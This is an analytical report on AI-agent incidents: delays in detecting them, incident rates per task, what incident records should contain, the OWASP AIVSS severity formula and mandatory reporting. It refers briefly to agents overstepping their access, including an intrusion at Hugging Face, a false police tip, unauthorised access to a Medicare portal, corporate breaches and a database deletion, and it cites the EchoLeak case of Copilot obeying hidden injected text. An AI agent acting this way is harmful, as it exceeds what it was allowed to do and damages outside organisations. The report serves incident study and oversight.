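| Hugging Face intrusion | 9 days | From the start of the intrusion on 11 July to OpenAI's discovery of its agents' role on 20 July |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days | From the tip on 18 July to its detection |
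| Access to Australia's Medicare portal | 84 days | From the access on 18 June to OpenAI's notice on 10 September |
| Breach of three companies by Google's Gemini | About four months | From the breach in May to Google's confirmation |

Published dates support the Hugging Face and Medicare intervals. The other two rest on the account in TechRadar of what Anthropic and Google disclosed.

These delays make recent months look safer than they were. A public tally of June and July incidents made on 1 September would almost certainly have missed both the Medicare access and the false police tip. A month can also look more dangerous than it was if companies search their old records and disclose incidents from several earlier months at once. Anyone plotting a trend should therefore date incidents by when they occurred and treat the latest months as incomplete.

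### Incidents per task

Even a complete count of incidents would need a denominator, such as the number of tasks the agents performed. Suppose one company's agents cause 12 incidents in 3 million tasks, while another's cause 4 in 200,000. The first company has three times as many incidents, but its rate is 4 per million tasks, compared with 20 per million for the second.

The second rate is also less certain because it comes from only four incidents. If incidents occur independently, its 95 percent confidence interval is about 5 to 51 per million.

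Neither the 30 disclosed cases nor the tally of 80 comes with a total number of tasks. Anthropic's July disclosure is an exception, with six runs out of the 141,006 reviewed, or about 43 per million. But only runs with internet access could have reached a real company, so their number would be a better denominator. The rate also doesn't describe ordinary office work, because these runs were hacking exercises.

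Companies would also have to agree on what counts as a task, because the incident rate is incidents divided by tasks. If an agent answers 50 emails in one session, an operator could count that as one task or 50, and counting 50 would make the incident rate 50 times lower.

### What an incident record must hold

Ezell and colleagues recommend what to include in a report about an agent and what to keep for investigators. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew up a similar list with input from 23 experts. Their paper is about attacks on agents, but they say their way of describing an agent could also be used for incidents that an agent caused, such as those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

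The table combines the main items from both papers.

| Item | What to record | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, and any person or agent that passed the task on | The developer or deployer; users have their own messages |
| Permissions | The accounts the agent used, how it got access, and how much it could do without approval | The user or deployer that granted access |
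| Tool calls | The tools available, those the agent used, its exact requests and the responses | Whoever runs the harness; the receiving service may log the requests |
| Context | Everything the model read, with its source, plus changes to memory and the model's written reasoning | The developer or deployer |
| Model version | The exact model and system version, settings and recent changes | The developer |

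Pustozerova and colleagues want records to separate what a design allowed from what the agent did. For example, a system may require a person to approve each release of code, but an investigator also needs to know whether anyone approved the release involved in the incident. They would also record whether the agent was acting under a user's identity or its own, because without that record its actions may look like the user's.

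Missing records limit what anyone can learn from an incident. In the EchoLeak case, Ezell and colleagues could not determine from public information whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a user's request or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. The two explanations call for different fixes, and finding out which is correct would require the activity logs and the model's reasoning.

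The victim often has none of the agent's logs because it never ran the agent. Services Australia could have recorded the requests that reached its portal, but not the instructions or reasoning behind them. The Mitiga executive points out in TechRadar that a developer can see which calls its agent made, but only the organisation that received them can see their effects. A full account therefore needs both sets of logs. The victim's logs are also valuable because the agent can't easily alter them.

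How long records are kept also matters. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Approved customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. A customer who discovered a failure after 72 days might therefore find no record of it. Pustozerova and colleagues say the EU AI Act requires organisations to keep logs for at least six months, which would cover every delay in the table above. They add that the Act doesn't specify that logs must include tool calls or changes to an agent's memory.

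### How AIVSS scores severity

The standard way to grade a vulnerability is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Its base score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how badly the exploit would damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. OWASP has built on CVSS with the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The latest version, 0.8, came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

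AIVSS starts with the CVSS 4.0 base score and raises it according to what the agent can do:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

To get the factor total, an assessor scores ten features of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds the scores. The features are autonomy, tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, work with other agents and ability to modify itself. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working attack method exists and 0.5 if the danger is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical.

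One of OWASP's worked examples has no attacker. A programming error leaves gaps in the logs of several agents running in parallel, so that nobody can reconstruct an incident afterwards. The score takes four steps:

1. The CVSS base score is 5.3, because the error slightly damages the integrity of the records and exposes no data.
2. Five factors get 1, three get 0.5 and two get 0, for a total of 6.5.
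3. With OWASP's default threat multiplier of 0.97, the uplift is (10 − 5.3) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 2.96.
4. With no effective safeguards, the final score is 5.3 + 2.96 = 8.26, which rounds to 8.3, or High.

If the assessor instead chooses a threat multiplier of 0.5 because nobody knows of a way to exploit the error, the uplift falls to 1.53 and the score to 6.8, or Medium. Neither choice fits well, because the multiplier measures how far attackers have got and this error causes harm without them. The severity band therefore depends on a judgement that hardly applies to this kind of failure.

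The DataTalks.Club deletion is even harder to score because it involved no vulnerability from which to calculate a base score. An assessor could treat the lack of deletion protection as the flaw, but would then have to imagine an attacker to rate how easily someone could exploit it. OWASP designed AIVSS to rank weaknesses for repair, so organisations need another way to grade incidents that have already happened. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry coalition CoSAI, recommends sorting them by severity, how far the damage spreads, regulatory exposure and the effect on customers.

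### Reversibility and harm to outsiders

Neither the ten AIVSS factors nor the impact ratings in OWASP's examples cover whether anyone can undo the damage. The memory factor concerns how long the agent keeps information, not how long the harm lasts. The loss of Grigorev's database would therefore get the same availability rating whether or not Amazon found a surviving copy.

AIVSS only partly captures harm to outsiders. CVSS 4.0 has separate ratings for damage to systems beyond the vulnerable one, and OWASP tells assessors to consider everything the agent can reach. These ratings suit an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, but they describe computer systems, not people. In another of OWASP's examples, false data leads a water treatment agent to shut off a city's supply. OWASP rates the impact on other systems as none, and the CVSS base score is 6.9. An example in which a criminal uses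 a faked identity to extort a chief executive gets 7.4. The final AIVSS scores are 9.2 and 9.3, so a city without water ranks slightly below one victim of extortion. OWASP advises readers to ignore differences within a band, but treating the two as equally severe would still understate the harm to the city.

### Adding up ranks

The ten ratings are ordinal, meaning they rank agents without measuring the distance between them. An agent with "full" autonomy has more autonomy than an agent with "partial" autonomy, but not necessarily twice as much. Adding the ratings treats every step as equal, both within a factor and across factors.

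Which agent looks more dangerous can depend on the choice of 0.5 for "partial". Suppose one agent has four factors at 1 and six at 0, for a total of 4, while another has all ten at 0.5, for a total of 5. The second agent ranks higher. If "partial" were worth 0.3, the second agent's total would be 3 and the first would rank higher.

OWASP acknowledges that the final scores are ordinal and warns against averaging them, but the addition inside the formula remains a problem. Reading the scores by band makes small differences matter less, but the choice of numbers can still move a score across a band boundary.

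The formula also pushes scores towards the top. All ten of OWASP's worked examples are High or Critical, although four have CVSS base scores of only Medium or Low. With the default settings, a flaw with a base score of 0.1 would score 7.8 in an agent with a factor total of 8. OWASP argues that a large uplift is a sign to restrict the agent instead of patching the flaw, which is good advice. But a company with several powerful agents would get a long list of High scores and little help choosing where to begin.

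Strong safeguards multiply the score by 0.67, so nothing that has them can score above 6.7, however much harm it could do if they failed. OWASP calls the multiplier provisional and wants to adjust it using evidence from real deployments.

A decision table would avoid the arithmetic. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, has drafted one for AIVSS in which the highest impact level covers threats to public safety, critical infrastructure or an organisation's survival. Assessors would still need to use judgement, but they could see which combination of answers led to each priority. A table could also include reversibility as a separate question, which matters more for agents than a more precise score.

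### Should companies have to report?

Voluntary reporting makes careful companies look worse. A company that searches 141,006 runs and publishes six problems appears less safe than one that never searches. Compulsory reporting would reduce this effect, but only if the rules also required companies to search, because a reporting deadline that starts on discovery doesn't apply to an incident that nobody has found.

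Existing reporting duties cover only some of the relevant cases. Sidhu and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents described here would fall below that threshold. Europe's newest reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, but *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as "aimed elsewhere" than at agents' excessive permissions.

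Companies have good reasons to worry about disclosure, since logs can contain customers' messages and trade secrets, and a candid account of a failure can become evidence in a lawsuit. Pustozerova and colleagues add that an attacker could deliberately cause an incident so that the report exposed confidential information. They suggest using broad categories instead of written narratives. This would protect privacy but could remove the detail needed to explain a failure that no attacker caused. Another company that read only "data loss" would not learn that an old state file had misled the agent. Keeping full logs for authorised investigators and publishing a shorter account would be a better compromise.

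Aviation offers some evidence that compulsory reporting can work. Pustozerova and colleagues describe EU aviation rules that combine compulsory and voluntary reports, remove identifying details and avoid punishing people for reporting. AI developers may be harder to anonymise, because only a few companies train the most capable models and a description of an unusual agent could identify its maker.

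An industry group was more cautious in slides for a May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It distinguished reporting to an authority from continuing exchanges among developers, researchers and governments. It warned against rules under which sharing a warning accidentally triggers a legal duty to report, and opposed deadlines too short for thorough analysis. Companies that might have to report have an interest in looser rules, but both concerns are reasonable.

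A developer isn't justified in waiting to tell a victim until it understands why the agent acted. It can send the affected organisation the time of the access and the accounts involved first, and its analysis later. The case for making notification mandatory is strongest for this early notice, because the victim may have no other way to discover the incident and its own logs may soon expire.

Small firms need lighter reporting duties. A firm with five employees that uses a vendor's email agent can't supply the model version or the agent's full context. It can report what it asked the agent to do, what happened, when it noticed and whether it recovered the data. The vendor already holds the logs, so it could attach the technical record and take on most of the burden.
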